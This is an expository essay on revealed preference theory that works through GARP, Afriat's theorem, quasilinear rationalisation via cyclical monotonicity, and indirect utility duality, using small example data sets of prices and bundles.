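# Recovering a utility function from approximately optimal choices

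## Choices, prices and the unknown utility function

Revealed preference theory is the branch of economics that infers preferences from choices. An observer knows the prices an agent faced and what the agent bought, and wants to recover the agent's utility function, which gives every possible purchase a number, higher for the ones the agent likes better. The agent is usually a shopper or a household, but the mathematics doesn't require a person. The classical theory assumes that the agent always chose the best option available. Real records seldom fit that assumption, so the harder problem is to recover the utility function of an agent that chose fairly well but not perfectly.

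Paul Samuelson started revealed preference theory in 1938 as a way to test the economics of demand against what people actually buy. Much of the early work assumed whole demand functions, which list what an agent would buy at every price and which no observer ever has. Afriat (1964), in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, published in a journal in 1967, worked from a finite list of purchases instead. Polisson and Renou (2016), in *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'*, credit Afriat with the first conditions both necessary and sufficient for such a list to fit utility maximisation. Hal Varian gave the central condition its present name, the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), in 1982. Afriat had proposed a measure of how badly a list of purchases fails in 1973, and Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, argued that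 economists should have focused on the size of the failure all along. Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, separately questioned the traditional "economic man", with his stable preferences and skill in computation. Simon's alternative, which Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) date to 1955 in *Satisficing*, is an agent that looks for an option meeting some aspiration level and does not optimise.

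### Bundles, budgets and rationalisation

Suppose there are $L$ goods. A bundle $x = (x_1, \dots, x_L)$ lists a nonnegative quantity of each good, and a price vector $p = (p_1, \dots, p_L)$ lists their positive prices. The bundle costs $p \cdot x = p_1x_1 + \dots + p_Lx_L$. A data set is a finite list of $T$ observations, each a price vector $p^t and the bundle $x^t$ the agent chose at those prices. A utility function $u$ assigns a number to every bundle, including those the agent never bought.

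*Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem* (Fostel, Scarf and Todd, 2003) gives the textbook account of demand, in which a consumer with a given income chooses the bundle with the highest utility from the budget set, meaning all the bundles that the income can buy. An observer usually sees spending but not income, so the budget model used here sets the agent's budget in observation $t$ equal to its spending, $p^t \cdot x^t$. A utility function $u$ rationalises the data set if every observed choice is optimal under it. In the budget model, this means that the same $u$ must satisfy $u(x^t) \ge u(y)$ at every observation $t$, for every bundle $y$ with $p^t \cdot y \le p^t \cdot x^t$.

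Every data set satisfies the definition as it stands. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out that a constant utility function rationalises any data set, because every choice is optimal for an agent that is indifferent among all bundles. Ruling out only constant functions would not help much, since a utility function that assigns 1 to each bundle the agent bought and 0 to all others also makes every purchase optimal.

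Under either function, the agent may have no use for leftover money, so we need a condition on $u$ that rules this out. One option is to require $u$ to be strictly increasing, so that more of one good and no less of the others always raises utility. *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index* (2026) includes this requirement in its definition. A weaker condition, local non-satiation, also works. It requires that arbitrarily close to any bundle there is another that the agent likes better. Under either condition, if the agent bought $x$ when $y$ cost strictly less, it could have afforded a bundle it likes better than $y$, so the choice implies that $u(x)$ exceeds $u(y)$.

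A bundle $x$ can describe choices other than groceries. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) allows $x$ to be a single pick from a menu, or a vector of probabilities with which the agent picks each item. The method needs only a list of numbers and a price for each entry.

### Two models of choice

The budget model uses only the ranking that $u$ puts on bundles. Agents with utilities $x_1x_2$ and $\log x_1 + \log x_2$ buy the same bundle on every budget, because the second utility is the logarithm of the first and the logarithm preserves order. Utility in this model is therefore ordinal. Saying that an agent "lost 3 units of utility" has no meaning, because multiplying $u$ by 100 would turn the 3 into 300 without changing any choice.

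The quasilinear model puts money inside the agent's objective. Allen and Rehbeck (2020), in *Counterfactual and Welfare Analysis with an Approximate Model*, set it up with one extra good $y$, priced at 1, which stands for money available for everything else. The agent maximises $u(x) + y$ subject to $p \cdot x + y \le I$, where $I$ is income. It has no reason to throw money away, so $y = I - p \cdot x$, and the objective becomes

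$$u(x) + I - p \cdot x.$$

Nothing the agent does about $x$ changes $I$, so income drops out and the agent simply maximises $u(x) - p \cdot x$. (The derivation lets $y$ go negative, to allow for borrowing.) No budget holds the agent back, only the expense. To rationalise a data set in this model, $u$ must make the extra utility of any other bundle no greater than its extra cost:

$$u(x) - u(x^t) \ \le\ p^t \cdot (x - x^t)$$

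for every observation $t$ and every bundle $x$, cheap or dear. The flat utility function is harmless here, since an agent that had one would buy nothing, and a single purchase is enough to rule it out.

Utility is now measured in units of money. With $u = \log x_1 + \log x_2$ as before, the quasilinear agent buys $1/p_1$ of good 1 and $1/p_2$ of good 2. Doubling the utility function makes the agent buy twice as much of each, whereas it would have changed nothing in the budget model. Adding a constant to $u$ still changes nothing, so the level of utility remains arbitrary, but differences in utility are now meaningful. If $u(x) - u(y) = 3$, the agent would pay up to 3 more for $x$ than for $y$. Lanier and colleagues note that we can speak of the utility an agent wasted only if such differences are meaningful.

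The quasilinear model is also the stricter of the two. If a strictly increasing $u$ rationalises a data set in the quasilinear model, it also does so in the budget model: for any $y$ that costs no more than $x^t$, the inequality above gives $u(x^t) \ge u(y) + (p^t \cdot x^t - p^t \cdot y) \ge u(y)$. The converse fails, as an example in Sákovics (2013), *Revealed cardinal preference*, shows. A shopper chooses one of two items, A or B. When A costs 1 and B costs 3, the shopper takes B. When B's price falls to 2 and A's stays at 1, the shopper takes A. These choices are consistent with the budget model, because the shopper may have had only 1 to spend in the second observation and so been unable to afford B. They are inconsistent with the quasilinear model, because the first choice requires B to be worth at least 2 more than A, and the second requires B to be worth at most 1 more.

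The models differ in how much the marginal utility of money, the value of one more dollar to the agent, may vary. Sákovics proves that they fit exactly the same data if the quasilinear agent's marginal utility of money may change freely between observations. In the example, the quasilinear model fits only if a dollar is worth at least twice as much to the shopper on the second occasion. That is hard to believe over a short period when the purchases are a tiny part of lifetime spending, and Sákovics concludes that empirical work should replace GARP with the stricter test.

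That goes too far as a general rule. The quasilinear model has no income effects, so a richer agent buys no more of the goods in question than a poorer one with the same tastes. Allen and Rehbeck (2019) concede in *Assessing Misspecification and Aggregation for Structured Preferences* that many economists find this obviously wrong. The model is a decent approximation for groceries over a few months, but a poor one for rent or for spending over decades. The budget model is the natural choice in those cases, and also wherever someone else fixes the sum to be spent, as in laboratory experiments that give each subject a budget and a set of prices.

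### A data set that no utility function fits

Lanier and colleagues open their paper with the following example, which will serve throughout as data set A. It has two goods and two observations.

| Observation | Prices | Bundle bought | Its cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 5 | 4 |

Both times the agent bought more of whichever good was dearer. In observation 1 it could have had (2, 1) for 4 and put the remaining 1 towards another half unit of good 2, ending up with (2, 1.5). It bought (1, 2) instead. For a strictly increasing $u$ that rationalises the choice,

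$$u(1,2) \ \ge\ u(2,1.5) \ >\ u(2,1).$$

In observation 2, the agent chose (2, 1) over (1.5, 2), which also cost 5, so $u(2,1) \ge u(1.5,2) > u(1,2)$. The two requirements contradict each other, so no strictly increasing utility function makes both choices optimal.

The quasilinear model fails too. Let $d = u(1,2) - u(2,1)$ be how much more money (1, 2) is worth to the agent than (2, 1). Observation 1 requires $u(1,2) - 5 \ge u(2,1) - 4$, so $d$ is at least 1, but Observation 2 requires $d$ to be at most $-1$.

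An observer who assumes exact optimality would collect every utility function that rationalises the data and find what they agree on, such as the smallest and largest possible values of $d$. But no utility function rationalises data set A, and the lower bound on $d$ lies above the upper bound. Allen and Rehbeck stress that this happens with any violation, "no matter how 'small'". If the prices in data set A were (1, 1.01) and (1.01, 1), with the same purchases, each purchase would cost 3.02 and the other bundle would cost 3.01. The agent's error would be only a cent each time, which nobody would call irrational, but there would still be no utility function that rationalises the data. The exact theory therefore gives no information about this agent's preferences, although the choices presumably reveal a good deal about them.

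Dziewulski and colleagues describe violations as very common in empirical work. In supermarket scanner data covering 375 goods over 26 periods, Allen and Rehbeck found that every household violated the exact quasilinear model. Varian attributed the problem to the tests being "sharp", meaning that data either pass or fail, with no allowance for an error term. He argued that consumers should not be expected to maximise utility exactly, and that nearly optimal behaviour is just as good for most purposes. The remedy is to let each choice fall short of the best by a limited amount, which brings utility functions back into the collection. The size and units of this allowance depend on the measure of error.

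### Where the error comes from

A violation tells the observer that something is wrong with the combination of agent, record and model. It does not identify the culprit.

The agent may have made a mistake. It may have used old prices, as in one of the cases that Lanier and colleagues consider, where a consumer fails to notice that prices have changed. Data set A fits this explanation well. If the agent mixed up the prices of the two observations, then each time it bought the bundle it thought was cheaper, at 4 against 5, and its choices no longer contradict each other. The agent may also have chosen the wrong bundle by accident, perhaps because the experimental interface was awkward. Or it may have been looking for a bundle that was good enough rather than the best one.

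The observer's data may be wrong. *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2018) lists common sources of error: people misreport their purchases in surveys, shop scanners record them wrongly, and customers use coupons that the observer never sees. An agent that optimises perfectly can then fail the test, so researchers who ignore these errors will reject utility maximisation too often. In data set A, a clerk filing the two price lists in the wrong order would be enough to cause the failure. Swapping the lists would correct this, just as it would correct for a forgetful agent, but here the mistake is in the records rather than in the agent's choices.

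Statistical tests cannot always distinguish the two, because the correction for each can be identical. Aguiar and Kashaev treat misread prices and slips of the hand in experiments as further forms of measurement error. In one much-used experiment, the exact test rejects utility maximisation for most subjects. When Aguiar and Kashaev allow for misread prices, they can no longer reject it, but when they allow only for slips in the quantities, they reject it strongly. Failing to reject a theory is weaker than confirming it, so the experiment does not settle whether the subjects were maximising anything. The result depends heavily on which form of error is assumed, and the purchases alone may not justify that assumption.

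The third possibility is that the agent chose well and the record is right, but the model leaves something out. Allen and Rehbeck name income effects, dynamics, the influence of other people, and limited consideration, where the agent never looks at some of the options. Tastes can also change with the season. The agent may also be more than one person. Aguiar and Kashaev applied a different test, of consistency over time, to Spanish households. They could not reject the model for people living alone but did reject it for couples, and they suspect the cause is treating two people's preferences as one. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, asks more generally whether inconsistent choices come from pursuing one preference imperfectly or several deliberately.

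A model can also be too narrow because researchers often restrict it to utility functions with a convenient formula and a few adjustable parameters, which may not match the true preferences. *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences* (Halevy, Persitz and Zrill, 2016) shows how to split the total misfit into the inconsistency that no utility function could remove and the extra misfit that comes from the formula. A richer formula would not help with data set A, because no strictly increasing utility function can explain those choices.

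For some purposes the observer does not need to know what caused the error. Allen and Rehbeck predict purchases at new prices without choosing among the explanations, by assuming that the model will be as far off at those prices as it was at the old ones. To judge whether a price change leaves the agent better or worse off, they do have to choose, and they assume, in the spirit of Simon, that the agent ranks bundles by $u$ and settles for one close to the top. If instead the clerk misfiled the prices, or the agent's tastes changed between the two observations, a utility function fitted on that assumption could match the purchases fairly closely and still misstate what the agent wanted.

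## Testing for exact optimality and constructing a utility function

Methods for agents that optimise approximately loosen an exact procedure, which tests whether any utility function rationalises the data and, if one does, constructs one. The running example, data set B, comes from Polisson and Renou. In it, an agent buys (4, 1) at prices (1, 2), then (2, 2) at prices (2, 2), then (2, 1) at prices (2, 1).

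### The table of costs and GARP

The test needs only a table of the cost $p^t \cdot x^s$ of each bundle $x^s$ at each observed price vector $p^t$. The agent's actual spending is in bold.

| Prices | Cost of $x^1$ = (4, 1) | Cost of $x^2$ = (2, 2) | Cost of $x^3$ = (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p^1$ = (1, 2) | **6** | 6 | 4 |
| $p^2$ = (2, 2) | 10 | **8** | 6 |
| $p^3$ = (2, 1) | 9 | 6 | **5** |

If $p^t \cdot x^s \le p^t \cdot x^t$, the agent could have afforded $x^s$ when it bought $x^t$, and we say that $x^t$ is directly revealed preferred to $x^s$. If $x^s$ cost strictly less, the preference is strict. We find these relations by comparing each entry of the table with the bold one in its row. In data set B, $x^1$ is directly revealed preferred to $x^2$, and both are strictly directly revealed preferred to $x^3$. The agent could afford neither $x^1$ nor $x^2$ when it bought $x^3$.

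Revealed preferences can also be chained. If $x^t$ is directly revealed preferred to $x^k$, and $x^k$ to $x^s$, then any utility function that rationalises the data has $u(x^t) \ge u(x^s)$, even if $x^s$ was too expensive in observation $t$. We call $x^t$ revealed preferred to $x^s$ if a chain of direct revealed preferences of any length leads from $x^t$ to $x^s$. GARP requires that no cycle of revealed preferences contains a strict one. Equivalently, if $x^t$ is revealed preferred to $x^s$, then $x^t$ must cost at least as much as $x^s$ at prices $p^s$. GARP allows a cycle in which each bundle costs exactly as much as the next at the prices where it was chosen, because the agent may be indifferent among them.

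Data set B passes because $x^1$ is revealed preferred to $x^2$ and $x^2$ to $x^3$, and no later bundle is revealed preferred to an earlier one. Data set A fails because each of its two bundles is strictly revealed preferred to the other.

The number of cycles grows exponentially with the number of observations, so checking them one by one is impractical for large data sets. Varian's method, which Fostel and colleagues describe, instead computes all the chains first. It takes each observation $k$ in turn and, for every pair $t$ and $s$, marks $x^t$ as revealed preferred to $x^s$ if the marks already lead from $t$ to $k$ and from $k$ to $s$. After the last $k$, every pair linked by a chain is marked. The final step is to look for a marked pair where $p^s \cdot x^t < p^s \cdot x^s$. For $T$ observations, the method takes on the order of $T^3$ steps, or about a billion for a thousand observations,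 which a computer can handle easily.

Dziewulski and colleagues cite a 1958 result by Rose that, with only two goods, any violation of GARP shows up in some pair of observations. Longer cycles therefore need a separate check only when there are three or more goods.

### Afriat's theorem

A locally non-satiated agent that optimises obviously satisfies GARP. Afriat's surprising discovery was that GARP is also sufficient. For a finite data set with positive prices, the following statements are equivalent:

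1. Some locally non-satiated utility function rationalises the data.
2. The data satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers $u_1, \dots, u_T$ and positive numbers $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_T$ such that, for all $s$ and $t$,
$$u_s \ \le\ u_t + \lambda_t\, p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t).$$
4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalises the data.

(A function is concave if the utility of a mixture of two bundles is never below the same mixture of their utilities.)

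In the inequalities, $u_t$ is the utility the observer assigns to $x^t$. The term $p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t)$ is how much more $x^s$ would have cost than $x^t$ in observation $t$, and it is negative if $x^s$ was cheaper. The multiplier $\lambda_t$ is the marginal utility of money in observation $t$, and it converts this cost difference into utility. For example, if $x^s$ would have cost 3 more, $u_s$ can exceed $u_t$ by at most $3\lambda_t$, and if it would have cost 3 less, $u_s$ must be at least $3\lambda_t$ below $u_t$.

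The inequalities in statement 3 come from calculus. A smooth concave function lies below its tangent planes, so $u(x^s) \le u(x^t) + \nabla u(x^t) \cdot (x^s - x^t)$. An agent that optimises and buys some of every good chooses a bundle where its marginal utilities are proportional to prices, so $\nabla u(x^t) = \lambda_t p^t$. Substituting this into the first inequality gives statement 3. Afriat showed that the inequalities have a solution even when the agent's true utility function is neither smooth nor concave.

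**From a utility function to GARP.** Suppose a locally non-satiated $u$ rationalises the data. Then $u(x^t) \ge u(x^s)$ whenever $x^t$ is directly revealed preferred to $x^s$, with strict inequality if the preference is strict. A revealed preference cycle containing a strict preference would therefore imply $u(x^t) > u(x^t)$, which is impossible, so the data satisfy GARP.

**From the inequalities to a utility function.** Given the numbers in statement 3, define

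$$u(x) = \min_{t} \left\{ u_t + \lambda_t\, p^t \cdot (x - x^t) \right\}.$$

Each term is linear and increases with the quantity of every good, so their minimum is continuous, concave and strictly increasing. At $x = x^s$, the term for observation $s$ equals $u_s$, and by the inequalities no other term is lower, so $u(x^s) = u_s$. If the agent could afford a bundle $x$ in observation $t$, then $p^t \cdot (x - x^t) \le 0$, so the term for observation $t$ is at most $u_t$. Hence $u(x) \le u_t = u(x^t)$, which means that $x^t$ maximizes $u$ among the bundles the agent could afford.

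The hard part is proving that GARP implies the inequalities, which Fostel and colleagues do by adding one observation at a time. Under GARP, there must be an observation in which no other bundle was strictly cheaper, at that observation's prices, than the one bought. Otherwise we could move from any bundle to one that was strictly cheaper when the first was bought, and keep going in the same way. Because there are finitely many bundles, we would eventually return to one we had already visited, completing a strict cycle, which GARP rules out.

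We set that observation aside and solve the inequalities for the others. We then put it back, giving it a $u$ low enough to satisfy the inequalities at the other observations' prices and a $\lambda$ high enough to satisfy those at its own prices. This works if every other bundle was strictly more expensive at its prices, because raising $\lambda$ then loosens each of the remaining inequalities. But if some bundle $x^j$ cost exactly as much as the one bought, $x^n$, raising $\lambda$ doesn't loosen the inequality for $x^j$. Fostel and colleagues deal with such ties before solving for the other observations. They treat $x^j$ as costing no more than $x^n$ at each of the other observations' prices, show that the altered table still satisfies GARP, and solve the inequalities for that table. The solution keeps the utility of $x^j$ low enough that $x^n$ can be given a utility at least as high without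 violating the other observations' inequalities.

### A finished utility function

In data set B, both other bundles were strictly more expensive when the agent bought $x^3$, so we set observation 3 aside. Of the remaining two, $x^1$ was strictly more expensive when the agent bought $x^2$, so we set observation 2 aside too. That leaves observation 1, for which we can choose any numbers. We take $u_1 = 6$ and $\lambda_1 = 1$.

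We now put observation 2 back. At the prices of observation 1, $x^2$ cost the same as $x^1$, so $u_2$ can be at most 6, and we choose $u_2 = 4$. At the prices of observation 2, $x^1$ cost 2 more than $x^2$, so we need $6 \le 4 + 2\lambda_2$, which means $\lambda_2$ must be at least 1. We choose $\lambda_2 = 2$.

For observation 3, the two upper limits on $u_3$ are $6 + 1 \cdot (4 - 6) = 4$ and $4 + 2 \cdot (6 - 8) = 0$, so we set $u_3 = 0$. At the prices of observation 3, the other bundles cost 4 and 1 more than $x^3$, so we need $6 \le 4\lambda_3$ and $4 \le \lambda_3$. We set $\lambda_3 = 4$.

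These are eight times the numbers that Polisson and Renou reach by a different route, and the factor makes no difference because utility in the budget model is ordinal. Putting them into the formula gives

$$u(x) = \min\{\, x_1 + 2x_2,\ \ 4x_1 + 4x_2 - 12,\ \ 8x_1 + 4x_2 - 20 \,\}.$$

The bundles bought have utilities 6, 4 and 0, as intended. In observation 2, the agent had 8 to spend at prices (2, 2), so $x_1 + x_2$ was at most 4. The middle term was therefore at most $16 - 12 = 4$, which is the utility of the bundle it bought.

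### The quasilinear test

In the quasilinear model, money is worth the same in every observation, so every $\lambda_t$ equals 1 and the inequalities become

$$u_s \ \le\ u_t + p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t).$$

There are no longer any multipliers to adjust, and GARP is not enough. If we add up the inequalities around a cycle of observations, the utilities cancel, leaving the condition that moving each bundle to the previous observation's prices must not lower the total cost. Any reassignment of bundles among price vectors breaks up into such cycles, so the data must satisfy cyclical monotonicity, which means that no reassignment of the chosen bundles among the observed prices lowers the total cost.

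The condition comes from convex analysis, where Rockafellar used it in the 1960s to characterise the slopes of convex functions. In *The Nonparametric Approach to Applied Welfare Analysis*, Brown and Calsamiglia gave necessary and sufficient conditions for a quasilinear utility function to rationalise demand data. They noted that when these conditions hold, consumer surplus is a valid measure of the consumer's welfare.

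We can see why cyclical monotonicity is sufficient by treating the observations as towns, with a road from $t$ to $s$ of length $p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t)$, which can be negative. Cyclical monotonicity means that no round trip has negative length, so there is a shortest route from a fixed starting town to every other. Let $u_s$ be the length of the shortest route to $s$. This route is no longer than the shortest route to $t$ followed by the road from $t$ to $s$, so $u_s \le u_t + p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t)$, which is the inequality we need. *A General Revealed Preference Test for Quasilinear Preferences* (Castillo and Freer, 2021) uses this construction and extends it to budgets with nonlinear prices.

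Data set B passes GARP but fails this test. The agent spent 8 on $x^2$ and 5 on $x^3$, or 13 in total. Buying them in the opposite order would have cost 6 each time, or 12 in total. The largest saving of this kind is the total money pump, a measure of error. Observation 2 requires the utility of (2, 2) to exceed that of (2, 1) by at least 2, while observation 3 requires the difference to be at most 1.

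As with Sákovics's shopper, the budget model still fits because the value of money can change. With multipliers, the two requirements become $2\lambda_2 \le u_2 - u_3 \le \lambda_3$, so a dollar must be worth at least twice as much to the agent in observation 3 as in observation 2. The values above, $\lambda_2 = 2$ and $\lambda_3 = 4$, meet this condition with equality.

Fostel and colleagues use the same network of roads to explain how the two tests are related. GARP rules out only "obviously negative" round trips, in which no road has positive length and at least one has negative length. The round trip between observations 2 and 3 has roads of length −2 and 1, so it is negative but not obviously negative. In these terms, Afriat's theorem is that if no round trip is obviously negative, we can multiply the lengths of the roads leaving each town by a positive $\lambda_t$ so that no round trip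 is negative. Here the lengths become −4 and 4.

If we drop observation 3, the other two satisfy cyclical monotonicity, because swapping their bundles would raise the total cost from 14 to 16. Starting from observation 1 with $u_1 = 0$, the shortest route to observation 2 has length 0, so $u_2 = 0$. The formula with both multipliers equal to 1 gives

$$u(x) = \min\{\, x_1 + 2x_2 - 6,\ \ 2x_1 + 2x_2 - 8 \,\}.$$

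Lanier and colleagues attribute another interpretation of cyclical monotonicity to Browning. The condition holds exactly when the agent could have been dividing a single total budget across all the observations to maximise the sum of its utilities. Such an agent would move money between dates until an extra dollar added the same utility at each.

### One of many utility functions

The construction left several choices open. We could have set $u_2$ to 6 instead of 4, and then $\lambda_2 = 1$, $u_3 = 4$ and $\lambda_3 = 2$ satisfy the inequalities. Call the resulting function $w$:

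$$w(x) = \min\{\, x_1 + 2x_2,\ \ 2x_1 + 2x_2 - 2,\ \ 4x_1 + 2x_2 - 6 \,\}.$$

The utility function $w$ rationalises data set B as well as $u$ does, so the agent's purchases can't show which is right. The two functions imply different preferences, though. The agent prefers (5, 0) to (2, 2) under $u$, by 5 to 4, but prefers (2, 2) under $w$, by 6 to 5.

Fostel and colleagues warn readers against "imputing too much meaning" to the constructed function, and give a more extreme example. Suppose that in every observation, each of the other bundles cost more than the agent spent. Then every possible ranking of the bundles comes from some solution of the inequalities. Such data pass the test but contain no information about how the agent ranks the bundles it bought.

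The concavity of the constructed function isn't evidence about the agent either. Consider an agent with utility $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, which prefers extremes to mixtures. On any linear budget, it spends everything on the cheaper good. An agent with the concave utility $x_1 + x_2$ can make the same choices at all prices. The first agent would swap (1, 1) for (1.5, 0) and the second would refuse, but choices from linear budgets can't reveal this difference. Samuelson wrote in 1950 that such regions of an agent's preferences are "shrouded in eternal darkness".

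Polisson and Renou trace the problem to the freedom to rescale utility. The data constrain only the order of finitely many utility numbers, so an observer can always make each increase small enough, compared with the one before, to satisfy concavity. In data set B, for example, the utilities 0, 4 and 6 rise by 4 and then by 2.

GARP does not guarantee every property we might want in a utility function. If an agent buys the same bundle, with positive amounts of every good, at two price vectors that are not proportional, then no smooth utility function rationalises its choices, because its indifference curve must have a kink at that bundle. Even a single purchase can rule out a utility function that always prefers a larger prize at the same probability. Dziewulski and colleagues give an example with two equally likely states, where a unit of income costs 2 in the first state and 1 in the second.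 An agent that buys one unit in the first state satisfies GARP trivially, but for the same money it could have bought two units in the second state, and so had the same chance of twice the prize. *A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Nishimura, Ok and Quah, 2016) gives a version of GARP that detects such mistakes by counting an option as worse than the chosen one if the agent passed up something that dominates it.

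Concavity becomes testable when budgets are nonlinear, because a curved budget can touch parts of an indifference curve that a straight one cannot. Castillo and Freer tested it in a laboratory with 65 students. Each student chose a contract from each of 20 menus of ten. A contract specified how many tables from an old Peruvian census to type up and the pay, which did not rise in proportion to the work. Some locally non-satiated utility function fitted the choices of 77 percent of the students. Of these students, a quasilinear function fitted 86 percent and a concave one 82 percent, but a function that was both fitted only 56 percent. So when prices are nonlinear, assuming concavity for convenience can rule out utility functions that fit the choices.

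The pass rate for the quasilinear model is high, whereas every household in Allen and Rehbeck's supermarket data failed. I would not conclude much from the difference, because the students made all their choices in one sitting and eleven of them always picked the same number of tasks, a pattern that all of these models can explain.

### Infinite data

Afriat's theorem covers finite data sets, but economists often work with whole demand functions, which amount to infinitely many observations. In *A Characterization of Rationalizable Consumer Behavior*, Reny (2014) proved that GARP remains necessary and sufficient for consistency with utility maximisation in any data set, finite or infinite. So if a demand function is inconsistent with utility maximisation, some finite number of choices is enough to show this.

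Reny's construction does not use multipliers. It defines the utility of a bundle $x$ through chains of observations. Each chain starts with an observation in which the agent could have afforded $x$, and the saving at this step is how much less $x$ would have cost than the bundle the agent bought. The next step does the same for that purchased bundle, and so on. The utility of $x$ is minus the largest total saving along any such chain. Bundles that the agent could never have afforded need a separate rule. Under GARP a cycle adds nothing to the total, so the total is bounded for finite data. Reny then extends the construction to infinite data sets by a limiting argument.

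The resulting utility function has weaker properties. It rises when the quantities of all goods rise, and it is quasiconcave, meaning that a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two. But it may have jumps, and it need not be concave. Reny gives the example of an agent with utility $x_2 + \sqrt{x_1 + x_2^2}$, whose indifference curves are straight lines that are not parallel. No concave function rationalises all of this agent's choices, although by Afriat's theorem, for any finite set of them, there is a concave function that does. In the quasilinear model, by contrast, Lanier and colleagues show that cyclical monotonicity guarantees a concave function even when the data are infinite.

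Reny acknowledges that the theorem has little empirical significance beyond Afriat's, since real data sets are finite. Engel curves, which show how an agent's purchases change with its budget at fixed prices, are a partial exception. Researchers often estimate them, and even one curve contains infinitely many observations. Nishimura and colleagues prove that a finite collection of Engel curves satisfies GARP exactly when a continuous, strictly increasing utility function rationalises it.

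Even unlimited data may not determine a unique utility function. In *The quasi-convex Rockafellar theorem*, De Pascale and Pegon (2026) extend Afriat's theorem to arbitrary data sets, with prices of any sign, under a weaker axiom that forbids only cycles in which every preference is strict. They stress that the utility function is neither unique nor canonical, and one of their mathematical examples shows why. Translated into choice terms, the example is an agent that picks a point on a line and likes 0 best. Its choices never reveal whether it likes −1 as much as 1, because every linear budget that contains both points also contains 0, which it would choose instead.

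### No utility function at all

When the data violate GARP, no utility function fits, however small the error. In data set A, where the other bundle was 1 cheaper each time, Afriat's inequalities require $u_2 \le u_1 - \lambda_1$ and $u_1 \le u_2 - \lambda_2$. Adding them gives $0 \le -(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)$, which is impossible because the multipliers are positive. A smaller error would bring the right-hand side closer to zero but leave it negative. The formula for $u(x)$ needs a solution to every inequality at once, so one bad pair among a thousand observations leaves the observer with no utility function.

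## Using indirect utility to link prices and choices

To measure how far a purchase fell short of the best one, an observer has to know how good the best one was. The indirect utility function gives the highest utility the agent can reach at each price vector. Samuelson (1965), in *Using Full Duality to Show that Simultaneously Additive Direct and Indirect Utilities*, associates the concept with Hotelling, Roy and Houthakker, among others. Under weak conditions the indirect utility function contains the same information as the utility function, so an observer can work with whichever is easier. Economists call this relation duality, which Blume, in *Duality*, describes as a connection between quantities and prices that follows from optimisation and convexity. An agent that makes mistakes violates the optimisation assumption, but most of the connection still holds, with an error term.

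### Indirect utility in the quasilinear model

For a quasilinear agent, indirect utility is

$$V(p) = \sup_{x}\ \{\,u(x) - p \cdot x\,\}.$$

("Sup" means the lowest number that no bundle exceeds, which is the maximum whenever some bundle attains it.) Income would only add a constant, so we leave it out. Since $V(p)$ is at least $u(x) - p \cdot x$ for every bundle, we have

$$u(x) \ \le\ V(p) + p \cdot x$$

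for every bundle $x$ and every price vector $p$, with equality exactly when $x$ is an optimal choice at $p$.

Now fix a bundle and let the prices vary. Each price vector puts an upper limit on $u(x)$, and the tightest of these limits is

$$\hat u(x) = \inf_{p}\ \{\,V(p) + p \cdot x\,\},$$

where "inf" is the counterpart of "sup" for minimums. If $x$ is optimal at some prices, the limit at those prices is $u(x)$ itself, so $\hat u(x) = u(x)$. So $V$ alone tells us the utility of every bundle that an optimising agent would buy at some prices. The step from $u$ to $V$ is the dual transform, and the step back is its inverse.

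With a single good and utility $u(x) = 2\sqrt{x}$, the agent buys until the marginal utility $1/\sqrt{x}$ equals the price $p$. It therefore buys $x = 1/p^2$, and its indirect utility is $V(p) = 2/p - 1/p = 1/p$. To recover $u(x)$ from $V$, we minimize $V(p) + px = 1/p + px$ over $p$. The minimum is at $p = 1/\sqrt{x}$, where the expression equals $2\sqrt{x}$.

Apart from signs, this is the Legendre–Fenchel transform of convex analysis, which *Utilities as Legendre duals of probabilities* dates to Legendre in 1787 and, in its general form, to Fenchel in 1949. A straight line of slope $p$, lowered until it touches the graph of $u$, meets the vertical axis at height $V(p)$. The dual transform gives this height for every slope, and the inverse recovers the graph as the lower edge of all the lines. The same essay compares this reconstruction to carving a convex shape out of marble with straight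 cuts.

### What the inverse returns

The function $\hat u$ is always concave because it is the infimum of affine functions of the bundle. It never falls when quantities rise, because prices are not negative. It is also closed, meaning that its value at a bundle is never below the values it approaches nearby. If $u$ has all three properties, the inverse returns $u$ by the Fenchel–Moreau theorem.

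If $u$ lacks one of the properties, the inverse returns the smallest function that has all three and is never below $u$. To see why, suppose $w$ has all three properties and is never below $u$. By the theorem, $w$ is the lower edge of the lines (or planes, with more goods) that lie above it. Each of these also lies above $u$, so it can't be lower than the line of the same slope we used to build $\hat u$. Hence $w \ge \hat u$.

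Suppose, for example, that one shoe is worth 1 to the agent, a pair is worth 3, and further shoes add nothing. At a price of $p$ per shoe, the agent gets 0 from buying nothing, $1 - p$ from one shoe, and $3 - 2p$ from a pair. Buying one shoe is never the best option, so $V(p) = \max\{0,\ 3 - 2p\}$. The inverse correctly gives $\hat u(2) = 3$, but it gives $\hat u(1) = 1.5$, halfway between the values of nothing and a pair. The true value of a single shoe cannot be recovered from $V$.

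This does no harm if the agent optimises exactly, since it then never buys a single shoe. But an agent that makes mistakes might buy one at a price of 1.5, ending up with $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$ when it could have had 0. It would lose 0.5, but an observer who uses $\hat u$ would see no loss. In general, $u$ and $\hat u$ have the same indirect utility function and $\hat u$ is never lower than $u$, so switching from $u$ to $\hat u$ can reduce the apparent loss from a choice but can't increase it.

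If some utility function explains every choice to within $\varepsilon$, a concave and nondecreasing one does too, so the observer can search only among those without making the fit worse. However, the fitted function may understate how much utility the agent loses through mistakes, and observing more choices at linear prices would not show whether it does.

### The optimisation gap

The difference between the two sides of the basic inequality is the optimisation gap,

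$$V(p) + p \cdot x - u(x).$$

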